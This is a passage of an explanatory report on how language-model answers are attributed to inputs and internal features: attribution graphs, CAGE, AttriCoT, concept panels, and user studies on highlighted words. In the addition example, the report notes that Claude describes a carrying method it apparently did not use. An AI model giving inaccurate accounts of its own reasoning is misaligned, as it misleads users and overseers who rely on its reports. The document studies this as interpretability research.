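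Editing one sentence gives better evidence than deleting it. If changing the date on page 9 to "1 May" changes the answer to May, the model can take the date from page 9 and uses that date instead of the one on page 1 when they conflict. But the two pages agreed in the original contract, and the model may process agreeing sentences differently from conflicting ones. Finding out which sentence supplied the date in the original run requires intervening on the vectors that carry the date through the model.

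## The steps inside the model that word highlights leave out

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight chat model at the time. They looked for the intermediate states behind particular answers, then changed those states to see whether the answers changed too.

Besides attention, each layer of a model contains units called neurons, which process each token's vector separately. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so its role is hard to describe. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement model that approximates the neurons' work with 30 million units called features, few of which are active at once. Many features respond to one recognizable thing, such as Texas, and the researchers labelled them by reading texts that activate them.

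To explain one token of an answer, they drew an attribution graph:

1. They ran the prompt and recorded which features were active.
2. They calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered later features and the logit of the token.
3. They dropped the features and links that contributed little.
4. They grouped features with related meanings by hand.
5. They changed these groups in the original model and checked whether the effects matched the graph.

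The groups are candidate mediators, and the links are candidate arrows between them. The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement model, not Claude itself.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude continues with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. It might also have memorized the answer from a similar sentence. The graph contained these steps, with the intermediate states in italics:

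- "Dallas" → *Texas*
- "capital" → *say a capital*
- *Texas* and *say a capital* → *say Austin* → "Austin"

Lindsey and colleagues tested the steps by pushing groups of features to a negative multiple of their original values.

| Change inside the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | *Texas* weakens, *say a capital* hardly changes, and Claude names another state's capital |
| Suppress "capital" | *say a capital* weakens, and *Texas* hardly changes |
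| Suppress *say a capital* | Claude continues with something other than a capital |
| Replace *Texas* with *California* | Claude answers "Sacramento" |

For the replacement, they first ran the same sentence with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" to find the features for California. Then, on the original prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model now answered with the capital of California, even though the prompt still said "Dallas".

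A word highlight for this prompt would probably show "Dallas" and "capital" in dark orange. Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" would confirm that the city matters. But a model that had memorized a list of cities and capitals would also answer "Austin" for Dallas and "Sacramento" for Oakland, and its highlight could look the same. Replacing *Texas* inside the model distinguishes memorizing the answer from working out the state first, because a model that only looked up the city would have no such step to replace.

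Claude seems to reach "Austin" both through the intermediate step *Texas* and through direct links from "Dallas", which also appear in the graph. The replacement experiment shows that the state represented in the intermediate step can determine the answer. It doesn't show how much that step contributed to the original answer, because the experimenters pushed the features far from their normal values.

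### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it described the method children learn at school: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. The graph for the answer showed two calculations running side by side:

- **Rough size:** the model adds something near 36 to something near 60 and gets a sum near 92.
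- **Last digit:** the model looks up that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Claude's account is partly right, because the method it describes and the one in the graph both combine the 6 and the 9, but Claude describes carrying where the graph has a rough estimate. According to Lindsey and colleagues, this mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add separately, as training adjusted it to get sums right.

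A highlight would mark 36 and 59 whichever method the model used. Changing individual digits wouldn't show which method it used either, because every digit affects the sum in both.

### Steps with no word to highlight

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in text that isn't about arithmetic. In an academic citation, Claude predicted that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995. The 6 came from the volume number, and the 9 came from 1959, the year before the journal started, a date the citation doesn't mention. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A highlight could mark "Polymer" and "36", but a reader would hardly guess from those that the model was adding.

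A medical example is closer to the father's question. Claude read about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe abdominal pain, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and raised liver enzymes. The user wanted to know which one other symptom to ask about, and Claude suggested visual disturbances. In the graph, the symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentions, and these activated features for its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude suggested asking about decreased appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem.

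The pregnancy had by far the strongest influence on the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure, so a good highlight would mark those two. A doctor would learn more from the word "preeclampsia", because it is a hypothesis they can check. Claude named preeclampsia when it explained its suggestion, so the doctor could have found the word by reading on. Claude's explanation matched the graph here, unlike in the addition case.

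Sometimes the important position in the text contains only whitespace. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Changing the planned word at the line break affected how the second line ended, but the same change at other tokens had no effect. The researchers found such planning in about half the poems they examined. This planning may help explain why attribution scores in the planted-suggestion experiment on Gemma often peaked on whitespace.

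### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published cases that worked. Even the graphs for those cases cover a small fraction of what the model does. The replacement model is an imperfect copy, so each graph includes "error nodes", which account for the difference between the two models but have no interpretation. The method also takes the attention weights as given. It can show that information about Dallas contributed to the answer, but not why attention moved that information to the end of the prompt.

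A graph can also leave it unclear whether the model took a particular step. In another medical example, Claude suggested asking a man with signs of heart failure about chest pain. That question helps distinguish heart failure from a blocked artery, but the researchers could not determine whether Claude had compared the two conditions.

Some of the tests are weaker evidence than they appear. The experimenters hold the model's states fixed up to a chosen layer, so certain effects before that layer match the graph automatically. A changed answer such as "Sacramento" is much stronger evidence, and Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the output as their most important check.

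A trained researcher usually understands the overall picture in a finished graph within one or two hours, though testing can take longer. That is reasonable for research, but no chat product could offer this analysis for every token of every answer.

### Influence through the model's own text

Some mediators are much easier to find because the model writes them down. If it writes "Warfarin thins the blood, and ibuprofen can cause bleeding" before its "No", anyone can read that sentence, and an experimenter can remove it.

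Walker and Ewetz designed their method, CAGE, for this situation. They object that existing methods score the direct effect of the prompt on each part of the answer and ignore the effect of earlier parts on later ones. CAGE can use scores from any of those methods:

1. For each sentence of the answer, score every earlier sentence in both the prompt and the answer.
2. Set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest so that they add up to 1.
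3. Multiply the scores along each route from a prompt sentence to the sentence being explained, and add up the products.

Walker and Ewetz call the result an attribution graph too, but it links pieces of text instead of features inside the model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the "No" gets 0.1 from "My father takes warfarin", 0.2 from the question about ibuprofen, and 0.7 from the model's own sentence about bleeding. That sentence gets 0.6 from the warfarin sentence and 0.4 from the ibuprofen question. The totals are:

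- warfarin: 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.52
- ibuprofen: 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.48

The direct scores alone would have made the ibuprofen question look twice as important as the warfarin sentence. For longer answers, CAGE puts all the rescaled scores in a matrix *A* and calculates *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …, which equals *A*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹, where *I* is the identity matrix. Attention rollout is similar, but it follows information from layer to layer instead of from sentence to sentence.

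Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on the arithmetic problems with filler sentences, among other tasks. With Qwen 3 8B and scores from replacing sentences, CAGE raised the share of original sentences that received a roughly equal amount of attribution from 0.230 to 0.425. It also improved the area under the deletion curve, lowering it from 0.195 to 0.154. With Integrated Gradients, the share stayed about the same and the deletion area improved only from 0.204 to 0.196. Across five scoring methods and four models, CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons of the share. It also did better in every deletion comparison in the paper's main results.

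The gains are consistent, but because CAGE discards negative scores, it can't show that a sentence counted against the answer. Walker and Ewetz report that the results were substantially worse when they kept negative scores or left out the rescaling.

Multiplying scores can also create an influence that doesn't exist. Suppose the user adds "Please be friendly", and the model writes "Good question! Ibuprofen can cause bleeding" before its "No". The request affects that text, and the text affects the "No", so CAGE attributes part of the "No" to the request, even if the request affected only the greeting and the "No" depended only on the statement about bleeding. Lindsey and colleagues warn of a similar problem with their graphs, where an effect that passes through several features may not exist in the real model.

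### Removing steps from written reasoning

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the links in the long reasoning that some models write before they answer. Their method, AttriCoT, splits the question, the reasoning and the answer into units such as sentences. It removes one unit at a time and records how the average log-probability per token changes in every later unit. It then fits this formula for each output unit *t*:

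log-probability of unit *t* ≈ γₜ + Σ αₛₜxₛ + Σ βᵣₜyᵣ

Here xₛ is 1 if question unit *s* is present and 0 if it is missing, and yᵣ is defined the same way for each earlier output unit *r*. The scores are α and β, and γ is a constant.

The model doesn't have to write anything new, so one run per removal measures its effect on every later unit. With 5 question units and 40 output units, 45 removals produce 980 scores.

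The drawback is that the later text stays unchanged. If the reasoning repeats that the father takes warfarin, removing this fact from the question may hardly affect the "No", even though the model might have reasoned differently without it. AttriCoT would show one link from the question to the repetition and another from the repetition to the "No". Measuring the total effect would require regenerating the reasoning, usually several times, which takes much more computation.

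Wei and colleagues compared AttriCoT with Thought Anchors, an earlier method that masks sentences, and with asking a language model to rank the units by importance. They removed up to 20 percent of the earlier units, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how much the log-probability of the target unit fell. The table shows the results for school maths problems (higher is better), using the better of two prompts for the language model's rankings.

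| Source of the ranking | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| Thought Anchors | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| The model that wrote the reasoning | 107 | 118 | 61 | 67 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 136 | 143 | 62 | 72 |

AttriCoT beat Thought Anchors in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The test favours AttriCoT somewhat, because both remove units and measure log-probabilities. That overlap could explain a small lead over Thought Anchors, but hardly the large gap between AttriCoT and the models' own rankings. On these problems, the models also ranked their own steps no better than GPT-OSS-120B did, so there is no sign that they had special information about which steps mattered. But GPT-OSS-120B is a much larger model, which may have hidden such an advantage.

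Reasoning often repeats steps, and removing one copy of a repeated step may change nothing, as with two words joined by OR. Wei and colleagues also tried removing pairs of units, which improved the results slightly. But their formula only adds up separate effects, so it can't represent that either of two steps would have been enough.

AttriCoT can also detect some influences that the reasoning leaves out. If a hint in the question changes the answer but the model never mentions it, the hint may still get a high score for its direct effect on the answer. Wei and colleagues make clear that the method does not cover what happens inside the model between the hint and the answer.

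### A chat platform that displays concepts

*Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) presents a chat platform from Guide Labs that shows users the model's internal states. The company opened it by invitation in June 2026 as a research preview. It runs on Steerling-8B, the model that learned to treat its mask token as a missing word.

A panel beside the chat lists the concepts behind the answer. When the user asks about the fauna of Africa, for example, the list includes "Wildlife". The model writes its answer in chunks, and clicking a chunk shows its concepts.

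The concepts come from an extra layer between the rest of the model and the logits. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), it splits the model's representation into three parts:

- about 33,000 known concepts, which the model learned from labelled text
- about 100,000 discovered concepts, which it found on its own
- a residual, which contains whatever is left

The model calculates a logit by multiplying its final vector by the candidate token's vector, entry by entry, and adding up the products. If the final vector is a sum of parts, the logit is a sum of the parts' contributions:

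logit = Σ aₖ(cₖ · w) + r · w

Here aₖ is the strength of concept *k*, cₖ is its direction, *r* is the residual and *w* is the vector for the candidate token. The sum covers both known and discovered concepts. In an invented example, a logit of 5 for "No" consists of 2.6 from *drug interactions*, 1.4 from *bleeding*, 0.4 from a discovered concept and 0.6 from the residual.

This split is exact, whereas LIME approximates the model's output. Setting *drug interactions* to zero would lower the logit by 2.6 if the other parts stayed the same. But as with word highlights, explaining why the model preferred "No" to "Yes" requires comparing the concept's contributions to both.

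Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept, which Guide Labs calls steering. Plant and Guo strengthen "Marine Sea Life" and get an answer about Africa's fish. In another example, the model describes a computer scientist as a man, and suppressing "Person-Role Nouns" makes the description gender-neutral. Plant and Guo say this gives more confidence that the chatbot can support hiring. One rewritten description is weak evidence for that, because neutral wording doesn't show that the model would judge men's and women's applications alike.

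Guide Labs reports that, on text held back from training, more than 84 percent of the contribution to each token comes from the concept layer. Removing the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is good evidence that the model uses the layer. But the 84 percent includes the discovered concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of an answer the labelled concepts account for.

### What the concept panel leaves unexplained

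The concept layer comes after the transformer layers, and the exact split covers only the step from concepts to logits. It does not show how the words of the question activated the concepts through the earlier layers. In the Dallas example, a concept for Texas might appear under "Austin", but the panel would not show whether "Dallas" had activated it.

The labels add to the problem because Madsen and colleagues created them with an automatic annotator that tags chunks of text, so a concept mostly describes a passage's topic or tone. The concept *drug interactions* could therefore be active on both the interaction route and the caution route.

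Clarity also shows passages from the training data, which Plant and Guo describe as the chunks most similar to the one the model generated. A similar passage didn't necessarily cause the output, since the model might have written the same sentence without being trained on it. Testing this directly would require training another model without the passage.

Clarity launched without word highlights. Plant and Guo promised to add "input attribution" in the following months, which would link the output to the most relevant parts of the input. Guide Labs had already included it in a February 2026 demonstration of the underlying model, but it is unclear whether Clarity now has it.

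All of this evidence comes from Guide Labs, which is looking for business partners for the technology. The examples are demonstrations the company chose.

### Do scores for internal features predict their effects?

Moving from words to internal features doesn't remove the need for interventions, as an October 2026 experiment on another model illustrates. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used GPT-2 Small, an old model with 124 million parameters. A sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting a model's vectors into features, gave them 32,768 features from one layer. They then took these steps:

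1. They trained a classifier to judge from the features whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative.
2. They used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed to the classifier's output.
3. They changed features inside GPT-2 and measured the effect on the gap between the logits of "wonderful" and "awful".
4. They calculated the rank correlation between the scores and the effects for 116 features.

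The size of a feature's score had a correlation of only 0.26 with the size of its effect when the classifier was linear, and 0.28 when it was a small neural network. The scores did not predict the direction of the effect, with correlations of −0.05 and −0.16, neither statistically significant. In the neural-network version, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a variant of gradient times input still agreed fairly well, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. A developer who compared the three methods might have trusted the scores just because they agreed.

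Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above a randomly chosen one 79 percent of the time. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the figure was 52 percent, about chance. They suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect.

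SHAP explained the classifier, while the interventions measured GPT-2 itself, so part of the mismatch may come from the classifier relying on features that GPT-2 doesn't use for this purpose. Steerling's concept contributions should avoid this problem because they are part of the calculation that produces the logit. Guide Labs could check how accurate the contributions are over a whole answer by suppressing concepts one at a time and comparing the results with the panel.

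### Is a complete account still the goal?

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand a model's mechanisms completely. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because of a growing need to investigate unwanted behaviour by Claude and other AI systems. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

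Another of Lindsey's reasons also affects methods such as CAGE and AttriCoT. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The more a model can solve without writing out its reasoning, the fewer written steps these methods have to score.

Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire are still optimistic about understanding models in detail. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* offers the working hypothesis that neurons only seemed hopelessly tangled, and that researchers can now understand most of them directly, even in models with trillions of parameters. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are predictable and that short descriptions can capture what they do. If this holds up, researchers could study a model without an imperfect replacement or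 error nodes. They would still have to trace how the neurons combined to produce a particular "No".

Faster tools for reading intermediate states are also improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which translates a model's internal vectors into the concepts they represent. In their preliminary tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions did. Such a tool might show "Texas" for the Dallas prompt without anyone drawing a graph. But a model can represent something without using it, so a researcher would still need to replace *Texas* with *California* and see whether the answer changed.

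## What users conclude from highlighted words

In the most relevant experiment, highlights made people decide faster whether to believe an answer. They also made people more willing to accept the answer, even when it was wrong.

### Highlighting the facts in a question

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, had chat models highlight the user's question themselves. HoT stands for highlighted chain of thought, and a chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its final answer. The method needs only a prompt:

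1. The prompt contains eight worked examples and an instruction to follow their format.
2. The model repeats the question and puts numbered tags around the key facts.
3. It writes its reasoning and answer, with the same tags around phrases that refer to those facts.
4. The interface turns the tags into coloured highlights, so a reader can see which statement uses which fact.

For the father's question, a model might tag "takes warfarin" as fact 1 and "take ibuprofen" as fact 2, then reuse both tags in a sentence about bleeding. The tags are a self-explanation. The worked examples teach the model to tag the phrases anyone would need to answer the question, but these may not be the phrases that affect the model's own answer.

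Nguyen and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, on 22 datasets. Compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the method raised accuracy by an average of 2.6 percentage points on arithmetic, 2.6 on reading and question answering, 2.5 on logic and 2.0 on a set of harder problems. The gain was larger on familiar puzzles with an altered condition, such as how many pairs of lions there will be after 13 months if the first pair is permanently infertile. The paper reports this gain as 11.4 points, but its results for the individual models and datasets average 9.0.

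Better accuracy doesn't show that the highlights are faithful. When the experimenters moved the tags in the example answers to random phrases, accuracy fell by 2.1 points but was still 1.2 points higher than without tags. Repeating the question also helped. At least part of the benefit therefore comes from the format rather than from tagging the right words.

### Faster decisions, more mistakes accepted

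For the human experiment, Nguyen and colleagues recruited 63 students, who each judged ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions. Half of the 120 answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw the answers with highlights, and the other saw them without. Participants had two minutes per answer and no scratch paper.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
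| Right answers judged right | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers judged wrong | 55% | 72% |

People with highlights accepted 45 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 28 percent for people without them. They were not only more trusting in general but also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They accepted right answers 39 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 51 points for people without highlights.

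The harm on wrong answers is better established than the benefit on right ones. Results varied a lot within each group, and a rough calculation from the reported spread suggests that a 6-point gap could easily be chance in a study of this size, while a 17-point gap probably isn't. Both gaps may be exaggerated because Nguyen and colleagues counted participants who ran out of time as having judged the answer to be wrong. The group without highlights was slower and presumably ran out of time more often, which would have raised its score on wrong answers and lowered it on right ones.

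Some of the mistakes people missed suggest how highlights can mislead. One question was how many field goals a kicker made in the fourth quarter of an American football game. The passage mentioned three, but the model did not highlight the last one and answered "two". A reader who checked only the highlighted facts would have found nothing wrong. In another case, the model highlighted the right facts about the cost of a music festival but did not subtract a club's contribution.

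Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still help in practice, because models are usually right. They estimate the share of answers that people would judge correctly as:

P = M × R + (1 − M) × W

Here M is the model's accuracy, and R and W are the shares of right and wrong answers that people judge correctly. Across 17 datasets, the estimate averaged 3.3 points higher with highlights. Based on the experiment's figures, the estimate is higher with highlights whenever M is above about 75 percent.

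The share of answers that people judge correctly is a poor measure of how well they check. For a model that is right 95 percent of the time, people would judge 83 percent of answers correctly with highlights and 78 percent without, but someone who accepted every answer unread would score 95 percent. The main reason to check is to catch mistakes, and people would miss more of them with highlights. Of the 50 wrong answers in every 1,000 from that model, they would accept about 23 with highlights and 14 without.

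### Helpful highlights don't ensure good judgments

An earlier study, *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024), found that the highlights people prefer may not improve their judgment. The researchers used a version of BERT that answers questions by copying a phrase from a short passage. They asked 40 people to answer such questions and either highlight the words that explained their answers or write an explanation. They also produced machine highlights with Integrated Gradients and a second gradient-based method.

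Another 136 participants then judged eight answers each, half of them wrong, with one kind of explanation or none. The researchers told everyone that the answers and explanations came from an AI.

On a five-point scale, participants rated the human highlights 1.2 points more helpful than those from Integrated Gradients. They judged 72 percent of answers correctly with human highlights, 81 percent with Integrated Gradients and 79 percent with no highlights. These differences were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that the less popular highlights worked better. Trust in the AI didn't differ significantly between the kinds of highlight either.

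Participants who trusted the AI more tended to judge fewer answers correctly (a correlation of −0.38), as did those who found the explanations more helpful (−0.26). Distrust was a good strategy here because half the answers were wrong. Over the whole experiment, including the written explanations, people accepted 95 percent of right answers but caught only 52 percent of wrong ones.

Pafla and colleagues suspect that people approve of a highlight when it marks the words they would have marked themselves. If so, people would favor plausible highlights whether or not they reflect what the model relied on. They call this tendency explanation confirmation bias and admit that they showed it themselves when preparing the study. They advise designers not to call saliency maps explanations.

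### Predicting the model's next answer

A user who understands why a model gave one answer should be better at predicting its answer to a related question. In June 2026, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used this idea to compare explanations, but their readers were language models, not people. GPT-5-mini made the predictions, and DeepSeek-R1 repeated some of them as a check. The test had four steps:

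1. A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered a question about a Wikipedia passage.
2. GPT-5-mini read the passage, the question and the answer, and predicted how the model would answer a second question about the same passage.
3. It predicted again after also reading an explanation of the first answer.
4. Hong and Roth calculated how much the explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions over 1,204 pairs of questions.

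For some explanations, MExGen, a removal method, gave words and sentences attribution scores, and a template turned the top-scored ones into statements about what the model had relied on. Other explanations were the model's own rationales, either a justification written after the answer or step-by-step reasoning written before it. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
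|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scored word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Top-scored sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Justification after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Naming a single word barely helped. When GPT-4o mini reworded the top-scored evidence into fluent prose, the gains were only about 2 points.

The large gains from step-by-step reasoning are limited evidence about the models themselves, because Llama's reasoning also improved predictions of the other two models' answers, by an average of 18.2 points. Most of the useful information was therefore about the passage, not about Llama. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine. The second question asked when that office was founded, so GPT-5-mini could easily guess that the model would decline to answer. A highlighted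 sentence may help in the same way.

Hong and Roth leave open how closely such predictions match those of human readers. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), an older experiment with people, gives little reason for optimism. It used classifiers that distinguish genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are only slightly better than chance at this, so participants couldn't predict the classifiers' answers just by judging the reviews themselves.

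Participants guessed the model's answer, then edited the review to make the model less confident. In practice rounds, some saw highlights from LIME or Integrated Gradients, and the model's output changed as they typed. The test rounds had no highlights.

People who practised with either kind of highlight were no better at predicting BERT's answers or lowering its confidence than people who practised without highlights. They did pay attention to the highlights, since more than 40 percent of all edits were on highlighted text. People got better at lowering BERT's confidence when they were shown which words generally counted towards "genuine" or "fake". Highlights on a single review don't give this general information, which came from a simpler model trained to imitate BERT.

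### Do people read highlighted words as causes?

There is little direct evidence on what users conclude from highlighted words in chat messages. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for non-experts, some participants assumed that attribution scores were causal, or that each feature worked independently of the others. But these participants saw bar charts and marked images, not highlighted chat messages.

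In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue on theoretical grounds that people interpret highlighted text as if it reflected human behaviour, which may not match the chain of causes in the model. Someone who sees "warfarin" and "ibuprofen" in dark orange would assume that the model had taken the interaction route, as a pharmacist would, even if it had taken the caution route.

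People can also misjudge the shading itself. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), the length of a word, the length of the sentence and repeated exposure to highlights all affected how important people thought a coloured word was. The researchers could correct for word length and repeated exposure. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reports that the shading of adjacent words also affects this judgement. A user might therefore misread an accurate score for "warfarin" because of how the words next to it are shaded.

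The closest test of a warning against reading explanations as causal used statements about what would have changed a prediction, rather than highlighted words. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) told participants that an AI system had predicted a low salary for a man called Tom. Some also read that it would have predicted a higher salary if, for example, he had owned an office plant or worn expensive clothes. These participants were more willing than the others to recommend such changes as a way for Tom to earn more. In a second experiment, the effect was weaker when participants were told that AI systems capture correlations, which are not necessarily causal.

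The warning addressed participants' mistake of applying statements about the AI, which could all have been true, to the real world. A user might do the same with a highlight, for example by concluding from a shaded "knee" that ibuprofen is bad for knees. Assuming that a highlighted word caused the model's answer is a different mistake, and the experiments don't show whether a warning would prevent it. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites research in which simple, permanent disclaimers could be effective, but that research measured people's reliance on AI answers, not their beliefs about causes.

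Letting users remove words and watch the answer change might correct false beliefs about causes, but none of these experiments gave chat users a highlighted question, let them remove words, and then asked what they thought had caused the answer. Arora and colleagues let participants edit the text freely, but the comparison group could do so too, so we can't tell from their study whether editing corrects such beliefs. Removing words one at a time could mislead users when another phrase carries the same information, as in the "blood thinners" example.

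### Highlights as an aid to checking

Highlights could be useful even if they reveal nothing about the model, because a user checking whether an answer is true may only need to find the sentence that confirms or refutes it.

*On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) tests this idea in a pure form, because a separate small model chooses the highlights after the answer is finished. Twelve participants judged answers with good highlights from this model, poor highlights from a version without its special training, and no highlights.

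| Highlights | Judgments that were correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 86.4% | 149 seconds |
| None | 84.1% | 172 seconds |
| Poor | 77.3% | 163 seconds |

With so few participants, the 2-point gain from good highlights could easily be chance. The averages also combine right and wrong answers, so good highlights might have led people to accept more wrong answers, as in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment. In *Explaining GenAI Output with the LLM Explainer*, NEC tells business customers that the technology helps build "trust and transparency". The product's name is misleading, because finding support for an answer doesn't explain how the model wrote it.

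*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also supports the use of highlights for checking. Participants checked AI answers using a full document, passages found by a standard keyword search, or a language model's explanation of whether the answer had support. They worked faster with the passages than with the full document, and their results were of comparable quality. They were also fast with the explanations, but relied on them too much and made more mistakes.

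*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) warns that people without the expertise or time to check an explanation judge it by superficial qualities such as fluency. *PaperTrail* reports that in that study, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

Evidence only helps people who read it. In a fact-checking experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 64 percent of participants opened both of the passages provided for every claim, and only three people opened none. Ordinary chat users may be less diligent and may treat a citation mainly as a sign of quality. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, but five citations did not raise trust further. They trusted answers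 with random citations less than answers with valid ones, so they didn't accept just any source.

There is a strong case for using highlights to check a model's answer when the answer is in the text and the user reads the marked passage critically. If a model answers that a contract starts on 1 March, a highlight on the right sentence lets the user confirm the date in seconds. But the user also needs some assurance that nothing relevant is unmarked, such as a later amendment that changes the date.

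Highlights from the model that wrote the answer are especially risky, because one misreading can produce both a wrong answer and a highlight that seems to support it. This might be why highlights did harm in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment while passages from a keyword search did not in another study, though neither study compared the two.

Highlighting words in the user's question helps little when the answer depends on outside knowledge. The father's question doesn't include the fact that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding, so the user can't check the "No" from the two highlighted drug names and needs the leaflet or a pharmacist.
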